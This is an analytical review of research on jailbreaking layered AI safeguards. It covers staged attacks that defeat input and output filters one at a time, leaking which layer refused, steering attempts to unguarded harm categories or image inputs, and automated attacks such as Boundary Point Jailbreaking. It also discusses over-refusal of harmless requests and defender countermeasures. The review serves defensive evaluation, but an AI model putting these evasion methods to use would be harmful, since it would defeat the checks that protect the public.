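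- With inseparable access, the attacker sees only what the pipeline as a whole returns.

Attackers also differ in how much they can see inside each part of the defence. Black-box access to a filter shows only whether it accepts or rejects, while white-box access also shows its numerical scores and internal workings.

The researchers regard semi-separable black-box access, where an attacker can tell which component blocked a request, as realistic. At the time of the study, Anthropic's API disclosed this for Claude Opus 4, and the researchers found that an outsider could infer it for GPT-5 from the model's behaviour over successive queries.

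Their target was a small open model, Qwen3-14B, with input and output filters made by prompting another open model, Gemma 2, with instructions and examples. This was the strongest pipeline they tried. The harmful requests came from ClearHarm, a collection of weapons-related requests with no plausible innocent purpose. An attack counted as successful only if a judge model gave the answer top marks for being both specific and convincing.

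First they tried a standard attack that rewrites each request using persuasion techniques. It made 40 independent attempts per request, without using the replies, and had a 0% success rate against this pipeline.

They then tried STACK, short for "staged attack", which develops a way past each component in turn and combines the results. To attack the input filter, a search program counted how many requests in a batch the filter let through. The count turned yes-or-no decisions into a graded score, so the program could detect small improvements. It is useful only if the attacker can tell the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals. With semi-separable access, STACK succeeded on 71% of requests.

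The 71% is the best result from four combined attacks, which varied in how well they worked even though each of their parts had done well separately. The parts also interfered with each other. Material meant for the filters sometimes made the model's answers less helpful or less relevant, and when the researchers removed the filters, STACK did worse than the standard attack. A method that beat one layer separately evidently did not always beat it in combination, although enough of them did for the attack to work.

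The researchers also tested an attacker who can't tell the layers apart. This attacker prepares the attack on a stand-in pipeline that they fully control, then uses it on the real target. The stand-in's filters came from a different model family and had simpler instructions. The attack succeeded 33% of the time.

It is tempting to treat the difference between 71% and 33% as the value of knowing which layer refused. But the two attacks differed in several other ways:

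| | Blocking layer visible | Prepared on a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Where the search ran | On the target pipeline | On the stand-in pipeline |
| Feedback from the filters during the search | Accept or reject | Numerical scores |
| Computing for the search | 507 GPU-hours, about $1,000 | 15 GPU-hours, about $30 |
| Success rate | 71%, the best of four | 33% |

The visible-layer attack used 34 times as many GPU-hours (hours on one of the specialised processors that run AI models) as the stand-in attack, and it had the advantage of being practised on the real target. The stand-in attack had more detailed feedback. It also had help that a real attacker in this position wouldn't have had, because the researchers picked the most promising candidates by checking them against the target's individual filters. McKenzie and colleagues note that an attacker could in theory choose by testing combinations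 on the whole pipeline, but this would take extra queries. Some of these differences favour one attack and some the other, so the 38-point gap could overestimate or underestimate how much the knowledge helped.

The rise from 0% to 71% is no better as an estimate. The standard attack had no component aimed at the filters and didn't use feedback, so much of the improvement may have come simply from attacking the filters at all.

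The comparison also depends on how many queries each attack sends to the target and how likely it is to be detected. After preparation, both attacks made up to 40 attempts per request. If all requests were equally difficult and the attempts independent, the visible-layer attack's 71% success rate would correspond to roughly 3% per attempt, and the stand-in attack's 33% to roughly 1%. Each visible-layer attempt would therefore be about three times as likely to succeed, but preparing that attack had taken many more queries to the target. Apart from the researchers' check on individual filters, the stand-in attack sent the target only the final attempts, and McKenzie and colleagues expect that monitoring would be less likely to catch it. An attacker who mainly worries about losing an account might therefore prefer it, despite its lower success rate.

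The stand-in attack's one known weakness is that the researchers couldn't build a working version that defeats an output filter that reads the answer as the model writes it. Some commercial systems have such filters. The researchers did find vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking components separately, so the general approach isn't limited to small open models. Developers have since replaced both models.

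### Knowing how a defence works

An attacker who knows which layer refused knows much less than one who has read the full design. Nasr and colleagues' study of twelve defences gives an idea of what the better-informed attacker can do, and it includes one direct comparison between an informed and an uninformed attack.

The study tested four types of defence. The first adds instructions to the prompt. Two defences of this type had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive search raised the rate above 95% for both. The second type trains the model to resist known attacks. One of these had a reported attack success rate of 2%, but the study's attacks succeeded 96% of the time against it and every time against another. The third type is filters. Three of the four tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. The last type relies on a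 secret that the attacker is assumed not to know.

In the tests on filters, the search program received the filter's decision and confidence score after each attempt, which is more than most commercial services disclose. The researchers didn't run a version that hid this information, so we can't tell from these tests how much it helped. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that took. A success rate above 90% under those conditions is therefore weak evidence of how many queries an attacker would need.

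The comparison between informed and uninformed attacks involves MELON, a secret-based defence against prompt injections planted in material that an AI system reads, such as a document or web page. MELON runs the system twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless summarising task. If the system tries to take the same actions in both runs, MELON treats the text as containing a hidden instruction. An automated search given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when the researchers gave the search full details of the published method and its code.

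Knowing the design therefore cut the share of failures from 24% to 5%. This is a cleaner comparison than comparing the two STACK attacks, because the defence and the general method of attack stayed the same. But it concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, and knowing the full design helps an attacker more than knowing which layer refused. The uninformed search had also found most of what it needed by trial and error, so knowing the design could add little. The gain might be larger against a defence that an uninformed attacker rarely beats.

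Human ingenuity can also make up for missing information. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people broke every defence they were given, even when they had only limited information and feedback. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on a subset of scenarios, where people succeeded in 100% of cases and the search in 69%. The figure for people pools all participants' efforts, so it doesn't mean that a typical person would beat the search.

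*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Uber on a guardrail that keeps a company's AI assistant to its intended tasks. Several language models attacked the guardrail over multiple turns. Some were told only its general architecture, some were also told the exact model behind it and how its prompt was organised, and some were given the word-for-word list of requests it was supposed to allow.

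The list of allowed requests helped attackers the most. Even with that list, the guardrail blocked over 85% of the attacks by the most capable attacker, compared with at least 90% in all other conditions. Knowing the exact model gave no further advantage to an attacker who already knew there was a guardrail, so identifying the product may not be worth much effort, at least for attackers who can't get a copy to practise on.

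In this experiment, the attacking models refused between 17% and 71% of first-turn attacks, which may have hidden differences between the conditions. All the attackers also started with the information that the system had a guardrail, so the experiment could not compare attackers with and without it, which is the comparison that matters most for reconnaissance.

### What feedback adds when the number of attempts is fixed

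A cleaner test would give two attackers the same number of attempts and let only one learn from the results. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) includes such a test in a larger benchmark. In each of 21 scenarios, one language model tries to make another break a rule of its assigned task, for example by revealing a password or approving unsafe code. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the previous ones.

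The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders, in 945 contests. Success rates were far higher over 15 rounds than in the first round alone:

| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at round 15, so a longer contest would probably have produced more successes.

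These figures alone don't prove that feedback helped, because an attacker with 15 rounds also has 15 chances to succeed. If each attempt against Gemini had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed about 14% of the time, not far below the observed 16.8%.

Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate control on three of the scenarios, giving every attacker 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those without this history won none of 36. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001). Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but excluding them still leaves 11 wins to none.

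This is strong evidence that an attacker can gain a lot from seeing earlier results, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the defender's replies. The attackers without history couldn't see their own past attempts either, so they may have repeated the same idea 15 times. An attacker that remembered its attempts but not the replies might have done better than zero. The attackers with history also saw full replies and the scorer's verdict, which contain much more information than a label naming the refusing layer. The defenders in this benchmark had no separate guardrail, so there were no guardrail blocks for an attacker to confuse with the model's refusals.

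The benchmark also shows that an attack can depend heavily on the system on which it was developed. The researchers replayed 62 successful attacks unchanged, and these worked 67% of the time against the same defender and 12% of the time against the other two. Results on the other defenders were uneven. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks developed on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. An attacker who prepares on a stand-in, as in the STACK study, may therefore do well or badly depending on the stand-in, and the 33% in that study comes from a single pairing of stand-in and target.

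Part of the attacker's advantage came from the defender's lack of memory. In another control, the same attacker succeeded in 31 of 54 contests against defenders that started fresh each round, and in 17 of 54 against defenders that remembered the conversation. Many public services let a user open a new conversation at any time, so an attacker can often face a defender with no memory of earlier attempts.

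### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to run the same jailbreak campaign with and without reconnaissance and compare the number of queries. Among the experiments above, STACK compares different attacks with different budgets, the MELON test concerns full knowledge of a design, and the control by Jain and colleagues concerns memory and feedback in general. The claim that knowing the refusing layer reduces the number of queries an attack needs is well argued and fits the available evidence, but the size of the reduction on a realistic system is unknown.

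The missing experiment would not be hard to design. It would run one attack program against the same pipelines, with the same harmful requests, under three conditions. In the first, the program would receive only notice that an attempt had failed. In the second, it would begin with reconnaissance and use the labels it inferred. In the third, it would get the true labels from the operator's logs. The difference in the number of prompts between the first two conditions, including reconnaissance prompts, would be the net saving. The difference between the last two, excluding reconnaissance prompts, would show how many extra prompts the labelling errors caused.

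A fourth condition with random labels would also be useful. An attack program that gets a label may change its approach more often, and this could help even when the label is wrong. If random labels produced the same saving as true ones, the benefit would come from changing approach more often, not from knowing the layer.

The attacking model would have to stay the same throughout, because the choice of attacker can easily outweigh the effect under study. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 17% of its contests as attacker and GPT-5.4 in 5%, against the same defenders and over the same number of rounds. The pipelines should vary in how many strong layers they have. The ideal arithmetic predicts no saving with one strong layer and a very large one with three, so averaging over all the pipelines would hide that difference, which is the most informative part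 of the result.

Researchers already have most of what they would need to measure the saving. McKenzie and colleagues have released the code for their pipeline, and Hackett and Garraghan have 162 configurations in which they know the true origin of each refusal. The saving would also depend on the length of the campaign, because an attacker can do reconnaissance once and use the result for every later request until the system changes. If the campaign covers 100 requests, 40 prompts of reconnaissance add less than half a prompt to each. For a single request to a system that gives way after 30 prompts, the reconnaissance would take more prompts than the attack.

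## What does an attacker gain from knowing which categories are guarded?

The answer depends on what the attacker wants. Some attackers will take any failure, like someone who wants a screenshot to embarrass a developer or a tester whose client counts findings. Others have a fixed goal, such as working malware, and gain nothing if the system gives them an offensive joke instead. Testers can have fixed goals too, such as when a developer hires them to find out whether a model will help with biological weapons.

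A list of guarded categories, whether from the provider's documentation or from probing, is much more useful to an attacker who will accept any failure than to one with a fixed goal.

### Moving attempts to unguarded categories

Suppose a system faces ten categories of harmful request. A guardrail covers five of them, and attacks there succeed 0.1% of the time. In the other five, attacks succeed 2% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know this and spreads 1,000 attempts evenly can expect

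500 × 0.001 + 500 × 0.02 = 0.5 + 10 = 10.5

successes. An attacker who sends all 1,000 to the unguarded categories can expect 20. If finding out which categories were unguarded took 40 attempts, the remaining 960 would still produce about 19.

Knowing exactly which categories are guarded can at most double the number of successes, however strong the guardrail is, because an even spread already puts half the attempts in unguarded categories. In general, if a share u of the attempts would have gone to unguarded categories without this knowledge, having it multiplies the successes by at most 1/u. The knowledge is therefore most valuable when the guardrail covers nearly every category. With nine out of ten categories guarded, an even spread yields 2.9 successes, and moving every attempt to the unguarded category yields 20, about seven times as many.

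An attacker without the list can also learn which categories are less guarded by testing them. They could spread the first 500 attempts evenly across the categories, see where they succeeded, and send the other 500 there. In this example, that would yield about 15 successes, about five fewer than with the list.

An attacker whose goal lies in a guarded category gains nothing by switching to an unguarded one, because successes there are no use to them. Knowing which categories are guarded might lead them to try another company's model, but it doesn't raise their 0.1% success rate in the guarded category.

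### Why the number of successes can mislead

A count of successful jailbreaks gives each one equal weight, however harmful it is, but developers generally put their strongest filters on the harms they consider most serious. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. It chose the first two areas because the model could give malicious actors help they couldn't get from sources such as search engines. Distillation fits the pattern less well, because Anthropic has a commercial reason to prevent copying in addition to its stated worry that copies would lack safeguards.

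The difference in severity can reverse the example's result. Suppose one success in a guarded category does as much harm as w successes in an unguarded one. The even spread then does 0.5w + 10 units of harm, and the concentrated attack does 20. The two do equal harm when w is 20. If w is 100, an attacker who moves everything to the unguarded categories nearly doubles the number of successes but cuts the harm from 60 units to 20.

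In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale that applies this idea to rating cyber jailbreaks. It has five levels, from informational to critical, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated informational. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same output today would be rated informational, because every scanner detects the flaw.

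A dispute over Fable 5 shows how much can depend on such a rating. Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for part of June. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that even its small Haiku 4.5 could produce the demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak had reached only the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic had an interest in a low rating, but its comparison with other models is a reasonable test that outsiders can repeat.

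### When an omission is an oversight

A category without a guardrail may still be harmful. The developer may have overlooked it, or a more capable model may have made it dangerous.

For earlier models, for example, Anthropic blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough, partly because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, its models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and they outperformed specialised protein models without being trained for the task. The skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. By Anthropic's later judgement, an outsider would have been wrong to take the narrow filter as proof that the rest of biology didn't matter.

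The Amazon case also led Anthropic to widen its safeguards. Although Anthropic considered the finding minor, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

Testers who accept any failure are therefore more useful than the weighted example suggests. A team that attacks only the guarded categories can measure the guardrail's strength, but it won't discover that a category is missing from the list.

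### Blurred borders between categories

The example also assumes that every request belongs to one category. In cybersecurity and biology, the same request can serve defence and attack.

*Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, describes two prompts that request the same actions, extracting secrets from a computer system and deleting its audit logs. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other because the prompts stated different purposes. A stated purpose is weak evidence, since anyone can write one. Irregular proposes judging a request by its technical content instead, and weighing the harm it could do against its value to defenders. Someone would still have to decide how much harm a given defensive benefit is worth. Irregular also acknowledges that its proposal doesn't deal with an attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking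 parts.

Anthropic's classifiers divide cyber requests into four groups. They are supposed to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and allow benign ones, such as fixing known flaws. High-risk and low-risk "dual use" requests fall between these. The high-risk group includes penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's system with permission. According to Anthropic, only context separates legitimate requests of this kind from harmful ones, so for now it aims to block them all. It allows many low-risk requests but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.

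Biology has the same problem. Anthropic points out that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from snake venom components that make blood pressure crash, and that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Even after the company narrowed its biology filter in August 2026, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

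These borders make the list useful even to an attacker with a fixed goal, who may be able to present that goal as something the guardrail allows. How much this helps depends on how well the guardrail judges content near the border, which an attacker can't learn from a list of category names. A wide safety margin makes this approach harder but causes more over-refusal.

### Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 by category

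The 0.1% and 2% in the example are invented. For measured rates in different categories, we can turn to Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Franco, who heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran automated attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The attacks came from four families:

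- In tree search, an attacking model writes several prompts, and the program develops the promising ones and drops the rest.
- In iterative refinement, the attacking model reads each refusal and rewrites the prompt.
- Persuasion reframes the request once, for example with an appeal to authority, and uses no feedback.
- Static obfuscation applies fixed changes, such as encoding the text.

A panel of AI judges then reviewed every apparent success. The June version used three judges and a majority vote. Franco's later revision used five and required four to agree, which lowered the number of confirmed harmful answers from 1,620 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Fable 5. The revised success rates were:

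| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| Iterative refinement (incomplete) | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% |

Franco concludes that adaptive attacks account for nearly all the remaining weakness, based on their making up 94% of confirmed successes for Opus 4.8 and 97% for Fable 5. But these figures include persuasion, which isn't adaptive. Without it, the shares are 76% and 92%.

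Even these shares probably overstate how much refusals helped the attacks. In the June results, 247 of the 477 successful tree searches against Fable 5 succeeded at the first step, before the program had any refusals to use. The adaptive attacks also had more tries. One "attempt" at iterative refinement could include 96 prompts, with 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams. The study is good evidence that automated search beats fixed disguises, but it doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of more tries.

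The results varied widely by category. These are the revised success rates for tree search, including those for Fable 5.1, a newer model that Franco added in the revision:

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Criminal and economic | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Content and cultural | 8.8% | 5.6% | 10.8% |
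| Ethical and social | 8.0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| Physical safety | 6.7% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Information and political | 5.4% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| Decisions and advice | 5.0% | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| Privacy | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Intellectual property | 3.3% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

The two original models differed most on cybersecurity, where Anthropic had strengthened its classifiers. On the same requests, tree search succeeded 83 times against Opus 4.8 and four times against Fable 5. Biology and chemistry are also guarded in Fable 5, but the study has no separate category for them, so the table can't show how well that filter worked.

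For an attacker willing to exploit any failure, the measured gain is again about twofold. Tree search succeeded against Fable 5 in 5.0% of cases overall and in 10.2% in the weakest category, child safety. Harm to children is plainly not minor, but child safety was not among the three areas Anthropic announced for the new classifiers. Anthropic may protect it in other ways, and the category mixes offences of very different gravity, from evading age checks to sexual exploitation. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that the most successful attacks are the least important.

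The 620 harmful answers Franco obtained can be consistent with Anthropic's report that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing produced no universal jailbreak, because each success got an answer to only one request, while a universal jailbreak has to work across a wide range of them.

Franco's figures don't show whether the refusals came from the model or from a classifier. In the tree-search and persuasion tests, Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of attempts and Opus 4.8 to 9%. When the models did respond, tree search succeeded at nearly the same rate against both, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Franco infers that much of Fable 5's advantage comes from declining to engage. But a classifier may have produced the empty responses, as Zhang and colleagues suspected when they saw many of them from another Claude model. In that case, the classifier would deserve much of the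 credit that Franco gives to the model. The comparison is also imperfect because the two models didn't answer the same set of prompts.

Both models now have successors. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which followed Fable 5.1, on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Opus 5 and then Opus 5.5 followed Opus 4.8. *Anthropic models* lists Opus 5.5 as active and Opus 4.8 as legacy, which means Opus 4.8 remains available but no longer receives updates (Anthropic, *Model deprecations*).

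Knowledge of weak categories can quickly go out of date, as the results for Fable 5.1 show. Compared with Fable 5, attack success roughly halved on child-safety requests and almost quadrupled on criminal and economic requests. Persuasion worked 0.4% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.6% of the time on Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model for the newer target, so the size of these changes is uncertain, but a stronger attacker wouldn't explain the drop on child-safety requests.

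### How much of the refusing the guardrail does

Zhang and colleagues investigated the question that Franco's figures leave open. The title of their August 2026 study, *0%, 45%, or 99%*, refers to the share of refusals that came from the guardrail in three tests. The guardrail (WildGuard), the two open models behind it, the set of harmful requests and the judge stayed the same. The tests differed in what the guardrail could read:

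| What the guardrail read | Blocked by guardrail, per 100 | Refused by model, per 100 | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in a picture | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can bring about either of the first two situations. The third can arise only in a laboratory, where the researchers gave the guardrail the original request in plain words while the model received the disguised version. A deployed guardrail never sees the plain request, because the disguise is meant to hide it. With this unrealistic help, attack success fell from 25–48% to 1%, and anyone reading a table of results would have credited the guardrail with the drop.

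Evaluators can make this mistake without noticing. The reference code for one defence had a single field for the prompt, so it couldn't record the benchmark's request separately from the text the attacker sent. Zhang and colleagues found related weaknesses when they examined a benchmark and the code of four other projects. They didn't find any published results inflated by the problem, so for now it is a demonstrated risk rather than a known error across the field.

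The size of the distortion depends on how a defence uses the plain request. Access to it made the guardrail look 24 to 47 percentage points better, but made no significant difference to a defence that rewords the input several times and picks among the answers, because the plain request never influenced the wording of those answers.

A third defence, ECSO, asks the model whether its own answer was harmful and, if so, has it write a safer one. Giving ECSO access to the plain request added 12 to 36 points. When the researchers tested each step separately, most of the effect came from the step that writes the new answer, because the model was now given an openly harmful question instead of a disguised one, and it refused. They had predicted that the gain would come mainly from a better harm check, but that step made no significant difference. In an earlier test on a Gemini model, ECSO had appeared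 to cut attack success by 63 points. When it could read only what the attacker sent, the cut was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

The tests with pictures are the most relevant to guarded categories. The text-only guardrails that caught most or all of the harmful requests written as text caught none of them when they were sent as pictures, because the guardrails never received the pictures. A multimodal guardrail, which reads both text and images, blocked 99 of 100 requests in each form.

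So a category can be guarded in one input channel and unguarded in another. An attacker with a fixed goal has no use for other subjects, but may gain a great deal by switching to the unguarded channel. That depends on the model behind the guardrail. Qwen3-VL, one of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, gave harmful answers to only 6% of the picture requests even without a guardrail, so the gap made little difference for that model.

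Even a high number of blocks can be misleading. WildGuard blocked all 100 of the text requests sent to it, but only three of them had obtained a harmful answer without a guardrail, so it can have prevented only about three. Zhang and colleagues stress that their measure shows which part of the system refused, not how much harm the refusal prevented. To measure the harm prevented, an evaluator has to run the same attacks with the guardrail removed. In that comparison, WildGuard lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points on the disguised requests in the second row of the table, though the smallest of the four reductions was not statistically significant.

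An evaluator also needs to know how the system treats harmless requests. In the Gemini tests, the setup with the lowest attack success refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless requests, so it looked safe mainly because it refused most requests, harmful or not. Multimodal guardrails may have a similar problem, since one that reads more can also wrongly block more. The study doesn't establish how often this happens, because the rates of wrongful blocking on its two sets of harmless prompts differed by a factor of six.

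A high total refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a guardrail works. The system that refused 91 of 100 picture requests had a text-only guardrail that blocked none of them. An operator who saw only the total might credit the guardrail and think it safe to switch to a more compliant model, such as Pixtral 12B, which answered most of the picture requests despite a text-only guardrail.

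## How can defenders take this advantage away, and at what cost?

The STACK attack works through a pipeline one layer at a time, so the attacker needs to know which layer is blocking. McKenzie and colleagues recommend that providers deny attackers this knowledge, or make it less useful, by making all refusals look alike, preventing response times from revealing the layer, keeping safeguard models private, and making those models unlike anything an attacker can download. They did not test these defences. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own private classifiers, but they have mostly made their refusals distinguishable from one another.

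### Refusals that look the same

If a filter always returns the same sentence, an attacker can learn to recognise it, because the model's own refusals vary with the question. McKenzie and colleagues suggest having the main model write the refusal when a filter blocks a request. The attacker would then see similar refusals whichever layer blocked the request, and couldn't tell whether a refused prompt had got past the input filter.

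A provider that wanted to hide its classifier layer would have to match the wording of refusals and also remove every other sign that a refusal came from the classifier, including differences in billing. Anthropic's API, for example, labels a classifier's refusals and reports zero output tokens when the classifier blocks a request before the answer begins.

Having the model write a short refusal takes very little computing. The larger drawback is losing features that depend on the label. Anthropic's automatic fallback sends a declined request to another Claude model, but only when a classifier declined it, not when the model did. Anyone who sees the switch therefore knows that a classifier acted, even if every label is removed. Anthropic could hide this by dropping the fallback, but people whose harmless requests set off a classifier would then get no answer, whereas they now get one from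 a weaker model.

Both companies have kept their labels so far. Anthropic tells developers in a billing guide that the category shows which classifier blocked a request. OpenAI's cybersecurity error code is less specific.

### Response times that don't reveal the layer

McKenzie and colleagues suggest hiding the speed of an input filter's refusals by running every request through all the stages, even after an early one has flagged it.

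Having the model answer requests that the input filter blocks would cost little in normal traffic. If the filter blocks 5 requests in 10,000, the model has 5 extra requests to answer. During an automated attack, however, the filter may flag a large share of requests, and the provider would pay to generate many answers that nobody will read. People blocked by mistake would also wait longer to find out. The provider could instead delay its quick refusals, which takes no extra computing, but the delays would have to vary as real response times do.

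Some differences would remain even then. A model's refusal is usually a few sentences long, while a harmful answer can be pages long, so a slow refusal suggests that the model complied and a filter blocked the answer. A provider could hide this only by slowing down the model's own refusals too.

Neither company seems to have taken this advice. Anthropic's count of zero output tokens reveals an early block regardless of timing. OpenAI uses delay as a first, mild step against a user who may be breaking its rules. This lets it look more closely without blocking anyone, but the delay also signals that the request or the user looked suspicious.

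### Safeguard models that attackers can't copy

An attacker who can't tell the layers apart can still practise on a stand-in system, which is how STACK reached its 33% success rate. McKenzie and colleagues say this is harder to prevent. They advise providers not to release their safeguard models or closely related ones, and not to offer them as a separate moderation service that attackers could query directly. Providers can also train a safeguard on private data, or build it from a model that was never public, so that an attack that works on a public guardrail is less likely to work on theirs.

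Anthropic's newer classifiers fit this advice well. The detectors that Cunningham and colleagues describe take the main model's internal activity as input, so nobody can run a faithful copy without access to that model.

Keeping guardrails private disadvantages people outside the large companies. Independent researchers can't examine a private guardrail, so its flaws may go unnoticed for longer. Small companies that can't afford to train their own will keep using public guardrails, which any attacker can download. Privacy also offers little protection against someone who develops an attack directly against the live service.

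### Filters that cover every kind of input

Zhang and colleagues found that a text-only guardrail can miss every harmful request sent as a picture. Defenders can fix this with a guardrail that checks all the input the model receives. Unlike the measures above, this works just as well when the attacker knows about it.

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, tested AI agents on 46 fictional biology tasks with a concealed hazard. In one, the user asks for help producing a protein and attaches a file with its sequence. The request looks routine, and only an analysis of the sequence reveals that the protein is toxic. Refusal rates on these tasks ranged from 1% to 62% across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent.

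Systems that refused many of these tasks also refused many legitimate ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rates, so a higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a system found the hazard. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters mostly reacted to wording. A filter that examined the attachments themselves would need some of a biologist's skills and much more computing time, and it would have to handle every file type the model accepts.

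The researchers also asked the models to judge the tasks instead of carrying them out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when told to do the work. The gain is small, and the sample was small because provider filters had blocked many of the tasks before the models could judge them.

### What Boundary Point Jailbreaking showed

All these measures still let the attacker see whether a request got through, which a provider can hardly hide. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that needs only this information. Davies and colleagues had run it in November 2025 on the classifiers that guarded two commercial models against biological misuse, and it produced a universal jailbreak for both.

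| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence attacked | Constitutional Classifiers | Input classifier |
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores come from a rubric that checks the answers for specific technical details, so 25.5% doesn't mean that a quarter of the requests succeeded. The averages with the attack exclude empty responses, which would lower them. With some basic extra prompting, the average for Claude rose to 68%. The questions differed between the two companies, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

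Anthropic's classifiers had held up well against human testers, who found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. The automated attack got past them for $330, not counting months of research. UK AISI's summary for general readers, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help.

Making refusals look alike would probably have done little to stop the attack. The researchers already had a simple human-made jailbreak that got past the model's own refusals, so an attacker in their position could assume that most of the remaining refusals came from the classifier. The attacker would still have received feedback, though it would have been noisier.

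The attack's weakness was that it triggered many flags. Davies and colleagues report a large number, without giving a count. They used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and they write that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on ordinary accounts. The experiment therefore tested only the classifiers, whereas an ordinary attacker would also have faced the risk of a ban. For this reason, UK AISI advises providers to look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as improving their classifiers. Better classifiers may not be enough on their own, because the attack can search for weaknesses in the improved version too.

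Both companies reproduced the attack and, according to UK AISI, developed measures against it. UK AISI doesn't describe those measures, but Davies and colleagues list some early findings that Anthropic shared. Detectors that monitor the model's internal activity may resist the attack better than classifiers that read text. Training a classifier on successful attack strings may help it recognise new ones. Switching at random between two similar classifiers may help even if the attack can beat each one separately, presumably because the attacker gets inconsistent feedback.

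Anthropic's newer system uses internal detectors of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is encouraging, but the older classifiers also looked strong after thousands of hours of human testing.

### Looking at many requests together

Batch-level monitoring looks for attack patterns across many requests instead of judging each exchange alone. If a filter wrongly flags one in 1,000 honest exchanges, an honest account with 1,000 exchanges will have one flag on average. If the mistakes are independent, about one such account in nine million will have ten or more. An account with 300 flags in 1,000 exchanges therefore stands out, even though any one of those flags could be a mistake.

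Boundary Point Jailbreaking would stand out by this standard. If only a tenth of its 660,000 queries to Claude had been flagged, it would have produced 66,000 flags, compared with about 660 from the same number of honest queries.

OpenAI acts on patterns of this kind. When a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the customer loses access to the model. Because one customer may be a company with thousands of users, OpenAI asks companies to attach an anonymous identifier to each user's requests, which lets it block one person. Without identifiers, a single attacker can cause the whole company to lose access. Mistakes are also serious here, because OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier.

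Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so it doesn't show how many people were trying to jailbreak a model.

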